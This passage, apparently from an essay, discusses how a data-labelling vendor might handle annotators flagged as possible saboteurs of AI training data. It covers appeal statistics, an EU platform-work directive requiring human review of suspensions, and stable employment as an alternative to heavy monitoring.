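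Appeals would correct some of the remaining mistakes. Suppose the vendor suspends all 1,770 flagged annotators and a person then reviews every case, clearing 90% of the honest annotators and mistakenly clearing 20% of the saboteurs. About 1,340 honest people and 57 saboteurs would get their accounts back. Of those still suspended, 61% would be malicious, compared with 16% before the review. For a while, the vendor could run extra checks on the cleared annotators' work before accepting it, which would limit the damage from the 57 saboteurs.

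An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires that a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must explain the decision in writing and reply to any request for a review within two weeks. These rights will help only if the reviewer has time to examine the evidence. Someone who must clear hundreds of cases a day will probably approve whatever the detector recommends.

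More stable employment could reduce the need for monitoring and the resentment it causes. A vendor that keeps the same annotators for years can judge them on more work, and the annotators have more to lose by cheating. But each member of a small permanent team would supply a larger share of the data, and permanent staff can have grievances too. SOMO reports that workers went on strike in January 2026 at Covalen in Dublin, which provides Meta with services that include AI training.
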